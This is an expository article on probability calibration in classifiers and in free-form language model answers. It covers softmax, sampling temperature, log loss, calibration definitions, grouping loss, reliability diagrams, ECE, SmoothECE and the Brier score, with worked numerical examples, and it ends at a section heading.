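# Calibration in classifiers and in free-form language model generation

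## Probabilities from classifiers and from language models

A machine learning system can attach a probability to each answer it gives. These probabilities are reliable only if they match how often such answers are right, a property called calibration. Calibration suits classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers, but takes more care to apply to language models, which write their answers in words.

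A multiple-choice question might ask "What is the capital of France?" and offer four options: A for Paris, B for Rome, C for Berlin and D for London. Exactly one option is right, so four probabilities that sum to 1 fully describe the system's uncertainty about the answer. Without the options, the system can respond with any text, and "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are both good answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use the open version to illustrate that a language model has a probability for each small piece of text it produces, but it is not clear how to get from those probabilities to a meaningful confidence in the answer.

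### Scores, softmax and confidence

A classifier assigns each input to one of K classes, and its designers fix the list of classes before training. The input might be a photograph and the classes species of bird, or the input might be a quiz question and the classes its four options. For each class, a neural network classifier computes one number, called a score or logit. Scores can be negative and need not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

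$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score of class k. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the terms sum to 1. If Paris, Rome, Berlin and London have scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to all four scores would multiply every exponential by the same factor and leave the probabilities unchanged.

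*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a classifier's prediction as the class with the highest probability, its confidence as that probability, and its accuracy as the share of its predictions that are right over a set of questions. In the example, the prediction is Paris and the confidence is 0.83. Since accuracy is measured over many answers, a single answer can't show whether 0.83 was a good confidence to give.

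The arithmetic relies on the classes being mutually exclusive. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that an image in class 17 is not also in class 29. Similarly, any probability assigned to Rome is unavailable to Paris, which is appropriate because both answers can't be right. Softmax also distributes all the probability over the listed classes, so if Paris were left off the list, the probabilities of the remaining options would still sum to 1.

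### Tokens and answer strings

A language model works with tokens, which are short pieces of text such as words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary typically contains tens of thousands of tokens or more. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and applies softmax to convert the scores into probabilities for the next token. When predicting a single next token, the model is therefore a classifier whose classes are tokens.

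Four-option questions pose little difficulty for measuring calibration because a single token carries the entire answer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the usual format, in which the prompt contains all the options and the model has to choose a letter. An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can read off those of A, B, C and D and treat them like the output of any other classifier.

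A longer answer takes many such steps. The model produces a token, the software appends it to the text, and the model computes a fresh distribution for the next position, until it produces a special token that marks the end. One exact sequence of tokens produced in this way is an answer string. Its probability is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

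In this formula, x is the prompt, $s_i$ is the i-th token of the string, and $s_{<i}$ is the tokens before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Paris" has probability 0.5 as the first token and that the end marker then has probability 0.9. The string "Paris" then has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Suppose also that "The" has probability 0.3 as the first token, and that the seven remaining steps of "The capital of France is Paris." have probabilities 0.9, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95. That string has probability 0.20. In practice, software adds the logarithms of the step probabilities, which gives the same result without multiplying many small numbers.

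The product of the token probabilities shrinks as a string gets longer, even when every token is likely. A string of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of only 0.12, and a string of 50 such tokens has a probability of 0.005. Some researchers compensate by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which amounts to dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens. The geometric mean is not the probability of the string or of any other event. Kuhn and colleagues note that this method has worked in experiments but has little theoretical justification so far.

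There are also too many possible strings to list each one with its probability, as one can for four options. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five tokens.

### Sampling and temperature

One can sample answers from the model. At each step the software draws a token at random according to its probability, continuing until it draws the end marker. Over many repetitions a string turns up about as often as its probability implies, so the string "Paris" in the example would be the answer roughly 45 times out of 100. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers to every question in their experiments. The alternative, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at every step. It always yields the same string, so it does not show what else the model might have written.

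Sampling temperature controls how varied the generated text is. The software divides every score by the temperature T before applying softmax. The table shows the effect on the four scores from the earlier example, now treated as scores for the letters A to D.

| Option | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Paris) | 4 | 0.979 | 0.831 | 0.579 |
| B (Rome) | 2 | 0.018 | 0.112 | 0.213 |
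| C (Berlin) | 1 | 0.002 | 0.041 | 0.129 |
| D (London) | 0 | below 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.078 |

Changing the temperature doesn't change how the options rank by probability. A low temperature concentrates probability on the top option, and sampling becomes greedy decoding as the temperature approaches zero. The probabilities become more even at high temperatures. Kuhn and colleagues tested the OPT family of language models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and found that higher temperatures produced more diverse answers but fewer correct ones.

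Probabilities estimated from samples depend on the sampling temperature. At T = 1, the share of samples that contain a given string estimates the model's own probability for it. At T = 0.5, the share estimates the string's probability under a sharpened version of the model's distribution. In the table, the same scores would give Paris a probability of 98% at one temperature and 58% at another.

### Log loss and entropy

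Training determines the scores of both classifiers and language models, usually by minimizing log loss, also known as cross-entropy. The log loss on one case is the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the outcome that occurred. For example, if a system gives its preferred option a probability of 0.8 on a two-option quiz question, the loss using natural logarithms is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 when that option is right and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 when it is wrong. If the system gave that option 0.99 instead, the loss when wrong would be 4.61.

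The average penalty is lowest when probabilities are accurate, rather than too high or too low. If the preferred option is right on 80% of such questions, giving it 0.8 each time produces an average loss of 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50, the lowest possible. Giving it 0.95 produces 0.64, and giving it 0.6 produces 0.59. Guo and colleagues cite the general result that expected log loss is lowest if and only if the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, given the input. This result concerns expected loss over all the cases that might arise, so a network that has memorised a finite set of training examples can do very well on those examples and still give poor probabilities on new ones.

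A language model's loss on a document is the sum of its losses on the tokens, which equals the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the whole string. A model that learns to predict the next token therefore also learns which strings are likely.

Entropy looks similar and measures something different. It is the average of −log p under the system's own distribution:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

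A two-option distribution of 0.8 and 0.2 has an entropy of 0.50. An even split has 0.69, the maximum for two outcomes, and a split of 0.99 and 0.01 has 0.06. The lowest achievable average loss given above was also 0.50, because entropy equals expected log loss when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. Entropy measures how spread out a system's probabilities are, and it is calculated without the correct answer, so it can be low even when the system is wrong. If a model gives Rome 0.99 and Paris 0.01 when the correct answer is Paris, its entropy is 0.06 and its log loss is 4.61.

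### Base models and post-trained models

A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining, in which it is trained to predict text by minimising log loss over a very large body of documents. Because it continues whatever text it is given, it may follow a bare question with more questions instead of an answer. Experimenters therefore give it a pattern to continue. Nakkiran and colleagues put five example questions with answers before each test question.

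A post-trained model is a base model trained further to follow instructions or earn reward. Most people who use a chatbot are using one. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of language models, describes a Base version and two post-trained versions, Think and Instruct, which both go through three kinds of further training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example responses, normally still with log loss. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring procedure assigns each a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward may come from a second model that predicts human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a math answer is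 correct.

The change of objective matters more here than the change in conversational style. Suppose that, on the available evidence, one answer to a question has a 70% chance of being right and another has 30%. Log loss is lowest when the model assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. But if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a model that gives the answers in those proportions earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while one that always gives the likelier answer earns 0.70. This kind of reward favours certainty whether or not the evidence supports it. Many training methods also penalise moving too far from the starting model, so the actual shift in probabilities has to be measured experimentally.

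Multiple-choice exam scores do not measure calibration, because they depend only on which option a model ranks highest. Two models can rank the options identically while one gives the top option a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.99. OpenAI found that the base version of GPT-4 and the version trained with RLHF did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, but this does not show that the two are equally well calibrated.

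### Chain-of-thought answers

In chain-of-thought answering, the model writes intermediate steps before its final answer. This often helps with problems that need several steps, such as arithmetic word problems, because the model can use the text it has already written. An experimenter can prompt a model to do this by including worked examples, and developers now also train models to reason at length.

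The intermediate text complicates the probability of the final answer. Suppose a model has written three lines of arithmetic that end in "so the total is". The next token may well be "18" with probability 0.99, but that figure takes the three lines for granted. Another sample might set the problem up differently and arrive at 24 with equal certainty. The probability of 18 given only the question is an average over every line of reasoning the model might write:

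$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid r, x)$$

In this formula, r is a chain of reasoning and a is the final answer. The sum has far too many terms to compute, so the practical way to estimate it is to sample whole solutions and count how often each final answer appears. Nakkiran and colleagues add that on hard problems the model usually cannot predict its final answer before the reasoning is complete. It plausibly can when asked something like what the capital of France is.

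### What it would take to trust the numbers

When a model chooses from a fixed list of options, its calibration can be tested by comparing the probability it gives to its chosen option with how often that option is correct. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) did this with practice questions for the United States medical licensing examination. Where GPT-4's probabilities averaged 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. Where its predecessor, GPT-3.5, gave similar probabilities, it was right only 55% of the time. The comparison covered only multiple-choice questions, and the paper described measuring calibration for long-form text as an open area of research.

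When a language model writes a free-form answer, it is less clear which probability to test. In the invented example, the model gave the string "Paris" a probability of 0.45 and the full sentence 0.20. Both answers are correct, and the figures don't imply that the model favored another city, because each is only the probability that the model will write that exact string. A classifier's 0.83 is trustworthy if predictions with that probability are correct about 83 times in 100. To apply the same test to a language model, one must first determine which event the probability should describe and whether the model provides a probability for that event at all.

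## What makes a classifier calibrated

Weather forecasters were the first to check stated probabilities against outcomes. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, a rate of 53%, so those forecasts were slightly too low. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) calls forecasters well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 30% probability occur 30% of the time in the long run. Users can accept such forecasts "at face value", as DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) put it in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*.

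### The definition

For a classifier, the event in question is that the prediction is correct. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ is the true class and $\hat{P}$ is the confidence. The vertical bar means "given", so the probability is the share of correct predictions among those with confidence p. In a finite sample, the number correct varies by chance. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier could easily get 76 or 84 correct out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8.

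A calibrated classifier's confidence must equal its accuracy at every level of confidence, which is a stronger condition than average confidence equalling overall accuracy. *CalArena* (2026), a comparison of methods for correcting calibration, gives the example of a model that is overconfident when it states 0.6, because the true frequency is 0.5, and underconfident when it states 0.9, because the true frequency is 0.99. If half its predictions were of each kind, its average confidence would be 0.75 and its accuracy 0.745, so the averages alone would suggest almost perfect calibration.

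### Three versions for several classes

The definition above concerns only the top class. In *Beyond temperature scaling*, Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) call it confidence calibration and distinguish it from two other conditions.

Class-wise calibration applies the test to each class separately. Among all inputs for which the classifier gives class k a probability of q, whether or not k is its top class, a share q must belong to class k:

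$$P(Y = k \mid \hat{p}_k = q) = q \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every } q$$

Full calibration applies the test to the whole list of probabilities at once. Among all inputs that receive the list $(q_1, \ldots, q_K)$, the classes must occur with exactly those frequencies:

$$P(Y = k \mid \hat{p} = (q_1, \ldots, q_K)) = q_k \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every list}$$

Full calibration implies both of the weaker conditions. Other names for it include multiclass, canonical, joint and strong calibration.

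A classifier can be confidence-calibrated and still fail the class-wise and full tests. Suppose it outputs probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for classes A, B and C on every input, while the true frequencies are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). It always predicts A with confidence 0.6 and is correct 60% of the time, so it is confidence-calibrated. It fails the other two tests because its probabilities for B and C do not match their true frequencies.

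A classifier can also pass the first two tests and fail the third. In *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019), Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues construct one that outputs six different lists of class probabilities equally often. Each row of the table shows one list, with each class's stated probability followed by its true frequency.

| List | Class 1 (stated / true) | Class 2 (stated / true) | Class 3 (stated / true) |
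|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% / 20% | 30% / 20% | 60% / 60% |
| Second | 10% / 0% | 60% / 70% | 30% / 30% |
| Third | 30% / 20% | 10% / 20% | 60% / 60% |
| Fourth | 30% / 40% | 60% / 50% | 10% / 10% |
| Fifth | 60% / 70% | 10% / 0% | 30% / 30% |
| Sixth | 60% / 50% | 30% / 40% | 10% / 10% |

None of the six lists matches the true frequencies, but the errors cancel out. Class 1 has a stated probability of 10% in the first two lists, and its true frequencies there, 20% and 0%, average 10%. The same holds for every class and every stated probability. It also holds for the top class, whose confidence is always 60% and whose accuracy averages 60%.

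Class-wise calibration does not guarantee confidence calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues describe a rare case with 40 inputs in which every class-wise frequency matches the predicted probability, yet the predictions with confidence 0.4 are correct only 35% of the time.

These gaps also occur in trained networks. Kull and colleagues examined an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after applying a standard correction to its confidence. A statistical test at the 1% level did not reject confidence calibration for the corrected classifier, but the same kind of test firmly rejected class-wise calibration. The probabilities for one class were off in the same direction at every level of predicted probability.

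When there are only two classes, class-wise and full calibration are equivalent. Confidence calibration can still be weaker, although Vaicenavicius and colleagues treat all three conditions as equivalent. Suppose a spam filter labels half of all messages "spam" and half "legitimate", always with confidence 0.7. If 80% of the "spam" labels and 60% of the "legitimate" labels are correct, the filter is correct 70% of the time and is confidence-calibrated, although neither label is correct at the stated rate. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) points out that in practice a confidence always comes with a named class, so users may well expect the stated rate to hold for each label.

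The type of calibration needed depends on the decision. Vaicenavicius and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose classifier gives "no creature" a probability of 0.9. The remaining 0.1 may be on "person" or on "animal", and the car might need to act differently in each case. Confidence calibration doesn't distinguish between the two, but it is enough for someone who only needs to know whether to trust the top answer.

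Full calibration is also much harder to check. If probabilities are rounded to the nearest tenth, a classifier can give 66 different lists of probabilities for three classes and 92,378 for ten, and each list needs enough cases to estimate how often each class occurs. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of cases needed to tell full calibration from a large departure from it grows exponentially with the number of classes. Confidence is a single number however many classes there are, which helps explain why most studies, including Nakkiran and colleagues' study of language models, work mainly with confidence calibration.

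### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

A calibrated forecaster can be useless. Suppose it rains in some town on 30% of days overall, on 65% of days after a rainy day, and on 15% of days after a dry day. The table compares three forecasters over 1,000 days.

| Forecaster | Stated probability of rain | Days with rain | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always states the base rate | 30% on all 1,000 days | 300 | 0.61 |
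| Uses yesterday's weather | 65% on 300 days, 15% on 700 days | 195 and 105 | 0.49 |
| Always knows the outcome | 100% on 300 days, 0% on 700 days | 300 and 0 | 0 |

All three are perfectly calibrated. The first states only the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, so it can't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. DeGroot and Fienberg call such a forecaster "well-calibrated but clearly useless" to anyone who already knows the base rate. They call the difference between the three refinement. Roughly, a more refined forecaster gives probabilities spread further towards 0 and 1 while staying calibrated. The base-rate forecaster is the least refined and the perfect forecaster is the most refined.

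DeGroot and Fienberg show that scoring rules like log loss split into a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part is zero for everyone in the table, so their log losses differ only because of refinement.

There are usually infinitely many calibrated classifiers for the same problem. Vaicenavicius and colleagues construct them by grouping inputs by any feature and predicting, for each input, the class frequencies in its group. A feature that uniquely identifies each input gives the best possible classifier, while one that is the same for all inputs gives the base-rate forecaster. Features between these extremes also give calibrated classifiers, however little they have to do with the class.

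High accuracy doesn't guarantee calibration. A classifier that is always correct but states a confidence of 0.6 is badly underconfident. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) describes calibration as "essentially orthogonal" to accuracy.

Accuracy, in turn, does not measure whether a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure of that is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half:

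$$\text{AUROC} = P(U_{\text{wrong}} > U_{\text{right}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(U_{\text{wrong}} = U_{\text{right}})$$

The uncertainty score U can be any number that is higher for less certain answers, such as 1 minus the confidence. An AUROC of 1 means every wrong answer has a higher U than every right one, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

Suppose a system gives three right answers with confidences 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers with confidences 0.7 and 0.3. These answers form six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

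Halving every confidence gives the right answers 0.45, 0.4 and 0.3, and the wrong ones 0.35 and 0.15. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which hasn't changed, so the same five pairs are ranked correctly and the AUROC is still 0.83. It therefore can't detect that halving a calibrated system's scores leaves them uncalibrated. Such a system's answers with confidence 0.9 are correct 90% of the time, and they are still correct 90% of the time after their confidence is halved to 0.45.

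Conversely, a system that answers 70% of questions correctly and states a confidence of 0.7 for every answer is calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its scores are all tied. A good result on one measure therefore doesn't imply a good result on the other.

An outsider who knows about the halving can correct it by doubling the figures. More generally, Dawid mentions the common suggestion that a user who has seen rain follow a forecaster's "30 percent" only 20% of the time should read it as 20%. DeGroot and Fienberg show that such a correction can bring a forecaster's calibration score to its maximum without changing the refinement score. Relabelling cannot help with the system that always states 0.7, because its figures don't distinguish one answer from another.

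### Groups and data sets

Calibration is measured across all predictions with the same confidence, so underconfidence on one group of questions can cancel out overconfidence on another. Suppose a system answers 100 history questions and 100 geography questions, all with confidence 0.7, and gets 90 of the history questions and 50 of the geography questions right. It is perfectly calibrated because it is correct on 140 of 200, or 70%, even though its confidence is much too low for history and much too high for geography.

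Grouping loss is the resulting loss of predictive quality. Tasche (2021) describes it in *Calibrating sufficiently* as the gap between the available information and the information the probabilities use. In the example, the subject of each question is available, and a system that used it would state 0.9 for history and 0.5 for geography. That system would still be calibrated and would be more refined.

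*Beyond calibration* (2022) estimated grouping loss for neural networks that process images and text. It found that networks can have substantially uneven errors even when they are calibrated, with or without a correction. For the image classifier ConvNeXt, grouping loss was larger than the loss from miscalibration. The estimates may be well below the true values, because the true probabilities are unknown and a method can only detect differences between the groups it compares.

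*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) compares the average confidence of a classifier built from decision trees with its accuracy in groups defined by ethnicity and education. Among white non-Hispanic people with some college education, confidence was 0.582 and accuracy was 0.548. Among Black non-Hispanic people with some college education, confidence was slightly lower, at 0.560, but accuracy fell to 0.482. The gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.017 to 0.116 across all the groups and was largest for Hispanic college graduates. The classifier was overconfident for every group, so it was not calibrated overall either. Lowering every confidence by the same amount would not change the differences between the groups' gaps.

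Language models show a similar pattern. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) divided queries by popularity and found that the relation between confidence and accuracy differed between the groups. It also used a decision tree to find groups from the data, since the errors may lie in groups that a person would not think of in advance.

Dawid proposes a more demanding version of the test, in which a checker may select any set of days, using only information available before each day's outcome, and then compare the average forecast with the frequency of rain on those days. The base-rate forecaster from the earlier table fails if the checker selects the days that follow a rainy day, when the forecast is still 30% but the frequency is 65%. Dawid proves that a forecaster whose beliefs obey the laws of probability, and who learns each outcome before making the next forecast,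 must expect to pass every such test. He sees this as a difficulty for the theory, because no realistic forecaster would have that much faith in his own calibration.

A system that is calibrated on one set of questions may not be calibrated on another. If the next set contains 20 history questions and 80 geography questions, and the system does as well as before on each subject, it will get 18 + 40 = 58 right out of 100. Its confidence is still 0.7, so it is now overconfident, even though the system has not changed.

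Calibration is a property of a system together with a set of cases. Nakkiran and colleagues stress that the definition "depends crucially on the distribution", and evaluate their language models on each set of questions separately. Guo and colleagues assume that the data used to train, correct and test a classifier all come from the same distribution, which may not be true in actual use.

A classifier's use can be adjusted for some known changes in the data. Silva Filho and colleagues consider a two-class classifier that is trained on equal numbers of positive and negative cases but will be used where positives are four times as common as negatives. Lowering the probability required for a positive prediction from 0.5 to 0.2 compensates for the change. This works when the class frequencies change but the cases within each class look the same as before. If the questions are harder or of a new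 kind, new evidence of calibration is needed.

### Acting on a calibrated confidence

The main practical benefit of calibration is that it lets a decision-maker calculate how confident a system should be before it answers. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and declining to answer scores 0. An answer with probability p of being right scores p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.8. With a calibrated system, the best rule based on confidence alone is therefore to answer when the confidence is above 0.8. If the penalty for a wrong answer falls to 1 point, the threshold can be recalculated as 0.5 without a new experiment.

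With a miscalibrated system, the calculated threshold can be badly wrong. After the halving described above, no answer has a confidence above 0.5, so a threshold of 0.8 would reject everything, including answers that are almost always right. Halving keeps the answers in the same order, so one could still find a good threshold by testing many on questions with known answers. But as Silva Filho and colleagues note, one has to repeat this search whenever the costs or the class frequencies change.

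Calibration also makes it possible to predict the number of errors before anyone checks the answers. If a calibrated system answers 600 questions above the threshold with an average confidence of 0.92, the expected number of wrong answers is 600 × 0.08 = 48.

Calibration does not guarantee that many answers will meet the confidence threshold. A system that assigns 0.7 confidence to every answer will answer all questions or none, depending on whether the threshold is below or above 0.7.

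Calibration also does not guarantee a good result for every group. In the history and geography example, suppose a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 2, so the threshold is 2/3. The system answers every question and earns an average of 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.1 points, gaining 0.7 per history question but losing 0.5 per geography question. Someone who asks only about geography would do better to ignore the system, even though its confidence is calibrated overall and above the threshold. *Beyond calibration* raises the same concern about decisions that affect individuals, since a classifier may be systematically overconfident for some groups and underconfident for others.

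Calibration guarantees even less about a single case. The UK Met Office once explained on its website, in a passage that Silva Filho and colleagues quote, that a dry day does not make an 80% forecast of rain wrong. The forecast would be in doubt only if, over many days with the same forecast, the share of days with rain was not about 80%.

*Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) warns that even a fully calibrated classifier can be far from the true probabilities for a given input, because calibration holds only on average over the inputs that the calibration condition groups together. A geography answer with a confidence of 0.7 belongs to the group of all answers with that confidence, of which 70% are right, but also to the group of all geography answers, of which perhaps only 50% are right. Narrower groups would give other figures, and a group containing only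 that answer would give 0% or 100%. Dawid doubts that people could agree on which cases are alike in every relevant respect, and he sees it as an advantage that we can test calibration without settling the "true" probability of rain on any given day.

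## Measuring and correcting a classifier's calibration

A neural network may give a confidence of exactly 0.8312 only once in a test, and one prediction isn't enough to measure how often such predictions are right. Evaluators therefore group predictions with similar confidence into intervals called bins, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

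A reliability diagram plots accuracy on the vertical axis against confidence on the horizontal axis, with one bar or point per bin. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) traces these diagrams to a 1977 paper by Murphy and Winkler.

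The table shows a classifier's results on 200 test questions, using bins of width 0.1. All the other bins are empty.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Number right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 100 | 0.95 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The first bin lies on the diagonal and the second lies 0.15 below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

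$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here n is the number of predictions, M is the number of bins and $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin m. In the example, ECE is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.15 = 0.075, or 7.5%.

The weights matter because, as Guo and colleagues point out, a reliability diagram does not show how many predictions each bin contains. If the upper bin held 190 of the 200 predictions, the two points would not move, but ECE would rise to 0.1425. Guo and colleagues also report maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.15 here. They found it very sensitive to the choice of bins and less suitable for small test sets.

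### How the bins change the result

Opposite errors inside a bin cancel out. Suppose that, of the 100 predictions in the lower bin, 50 have confidence 0.62 and 40 of these are right, while the other 50 have confidence 0.68 and 25 of these are right. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both still 0.65, so its gap is still zero. Bins of width 0.05 would separate the two groups, and each group would have a gap of 0.18. If the other 100 predictions all have confidence 0.95, the narrower bins raise ECE from 0.075 to ¼ × 0.18 + ¼ × 0.18 + ½ × 0.15 = 0.165, although the classifier and the data are the same.

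Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem, making a calibrated classifier look miscalibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier always has confidence 0.8. If each bin held a single prediction, 80% of bins would be expected to have an accuracy of 1, a gap of 0.2, and the other 20% an accuracy of 0, a gap of 0.8. The average gap would be 0.32, all of it due to chance. It falls to about 0.10 with ten predictions per bin and 0.03 with a hundred.

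*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) describes both effects and shows that they can reverse a conclusion. The paper compares many versions of one family of image classifiers, and whether the more accurate versions appeared better or worse calibrated depended on the number of bins. Adding bins raises the ECE of the less accurate versions more, because chance gaps tend to be larger when accuracy is near 50% than near 100%.

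There is no standard choice of bins. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, whereas Minderer and colleagues use 100 bins that each contain the same number of predictions. ECE figures from different studies are therefore not strictly comparable. The choice of bins also affects the diagrams. *Calibrate* (2022) shows one for a breast cancer classifier that changes considerably when the number of bins goes from 8 to 10.

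ECE can jump after a tiny change in the predicted probabilities, even with unlimited data and no bins. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examines this flaw. For example, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day in a town where it rains on half of all days has an ECE of zero. If the forecaster instead says 50.1% on the days when it will rain and 49.9% on the other days, the ECE rises to 0.499, because it always rains after "50.1%" and never after "49.9%". With 10 equal bins, the binned ECE is also 0.499 because a boundary at 50% separates the two forecasts, but with 15 it is zero because both forecasts fall in the same bin.

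### SmoothECE

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with a moving average. For each prediction, they take the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the confidence. At every point t on the confidence scale, they then average these differences, giving most weight to predictions with confidence near t. The weights follow a bell curve of width σ, which is folded back at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside the scale. SmoothECE adds up the size of the result over the whole scale:

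$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_\sigma(t, p_i)\,(y_i - p_i)\right| dt$$

Here $p_i$ is the confidence of prediction i, $y_i$ is its outcome and $K_\sigma$ is the bell curve. The absolute value comes after the averaging, so opposite errors cancel if their confidences are close together relative to σ.

Increasing the curve's width, σ, allows more cancellation, so the error falls or stays the same, and it equals σ at exactly one width. SmoothECE is the error at that width, so the user does not choose σ. The curve is therefore wider for a badly calibrated classifier than for a nearly calibrated one.

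In the original example with 200 predictions, nothing cancels and SmoothECE is 0.075, the same as ECE. In the version with hidden errors at 0.62 and 0.68, it is about 0.097. The two errors are only 0.06 apart, so they mostly cancel at that width, whereas they cancel completely in the wide bin. For the forecaster who says 50.1% and 49.9%, SmoothECE is about 0.02, while binning gives 0 or 0.499.

Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that this good behaviour holds in general. They define a predictor's distance from calibration as, roughly, the smallest average change in its probabilities that would make it calibrated. SmoothECE is always at least half this distance and at most twice its square root. The rain forecaster is at most 0.001 away from calibration, so its SmoothECE must be below 0.064.

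The definition is for events with two outcomes. A prediction is either right or wrong, so the definition applies directly to confidence calibration. Bins are still a reasonable choice when a system uses only a few probabilities. For example, Finnish rain forecasts come in multiples of 10%, so each multiple can have its own bin.

### The Brier score

All these measures give a perfect result to a classifier that states the same base rate for every input, as Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, note for ECE. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards telling cases apart. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

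$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Like log loss, the Brier score is lowest on average when the stated probabilities are the true ones.

If all the predictions in a group have the same confidence, the group's score is accuracy × (1 − accuracy) plus the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The table applies this formula to the original 200 predictions, assuming that each prediction's confidence equals the average for its bin.

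| Group | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.65, accuracy 0.65 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |
| Confidence 0.95, accuracy 0.80 | 0.0225 | 0.1600 | 0.1825 |
| All 200 predictions | 0.0113 | 0.1938 | 0.2050 |

The refinement part is small when, in each group, almost all the predictions are correct or almost all are wrong. *Calibeating* (2022) describes it as the lowest Brier score that relabelling the forecasts can achieve. Changing every 0.95 forecast to 0.80 would remove the calibration part and leave a Brier score of 0.1938.

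*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits Murphy (1973) with splitting the refinement part into uncertainty minus resolution. Uncertainty is the score for always stating the base rate, and resolution measures how much accuracy varies between groups. Overall accuracy in the example is 72.5%, so uncertainty is 0.725 × 0.275 = 0.1994 and resolution is 0.0056. The calibration part, 0.0113, is larger than the resolution, so the classifier scores worse than a system that always states 0.725, even though its confidence contains information. After relabelling, the classifier scores better than that system. Silva Filho and colleagues note that researchers have also called the refinement part "sharpness" and "resolution".

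The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the predictions separate the classes, so it can improve without any improvement in calibration. Minderer and colleagues found that the score was highly correlated with classification error across image models, and they had to remove the effect of that error statistically before using the score to compare calibration.

### Overconfidence in the networks of 2017

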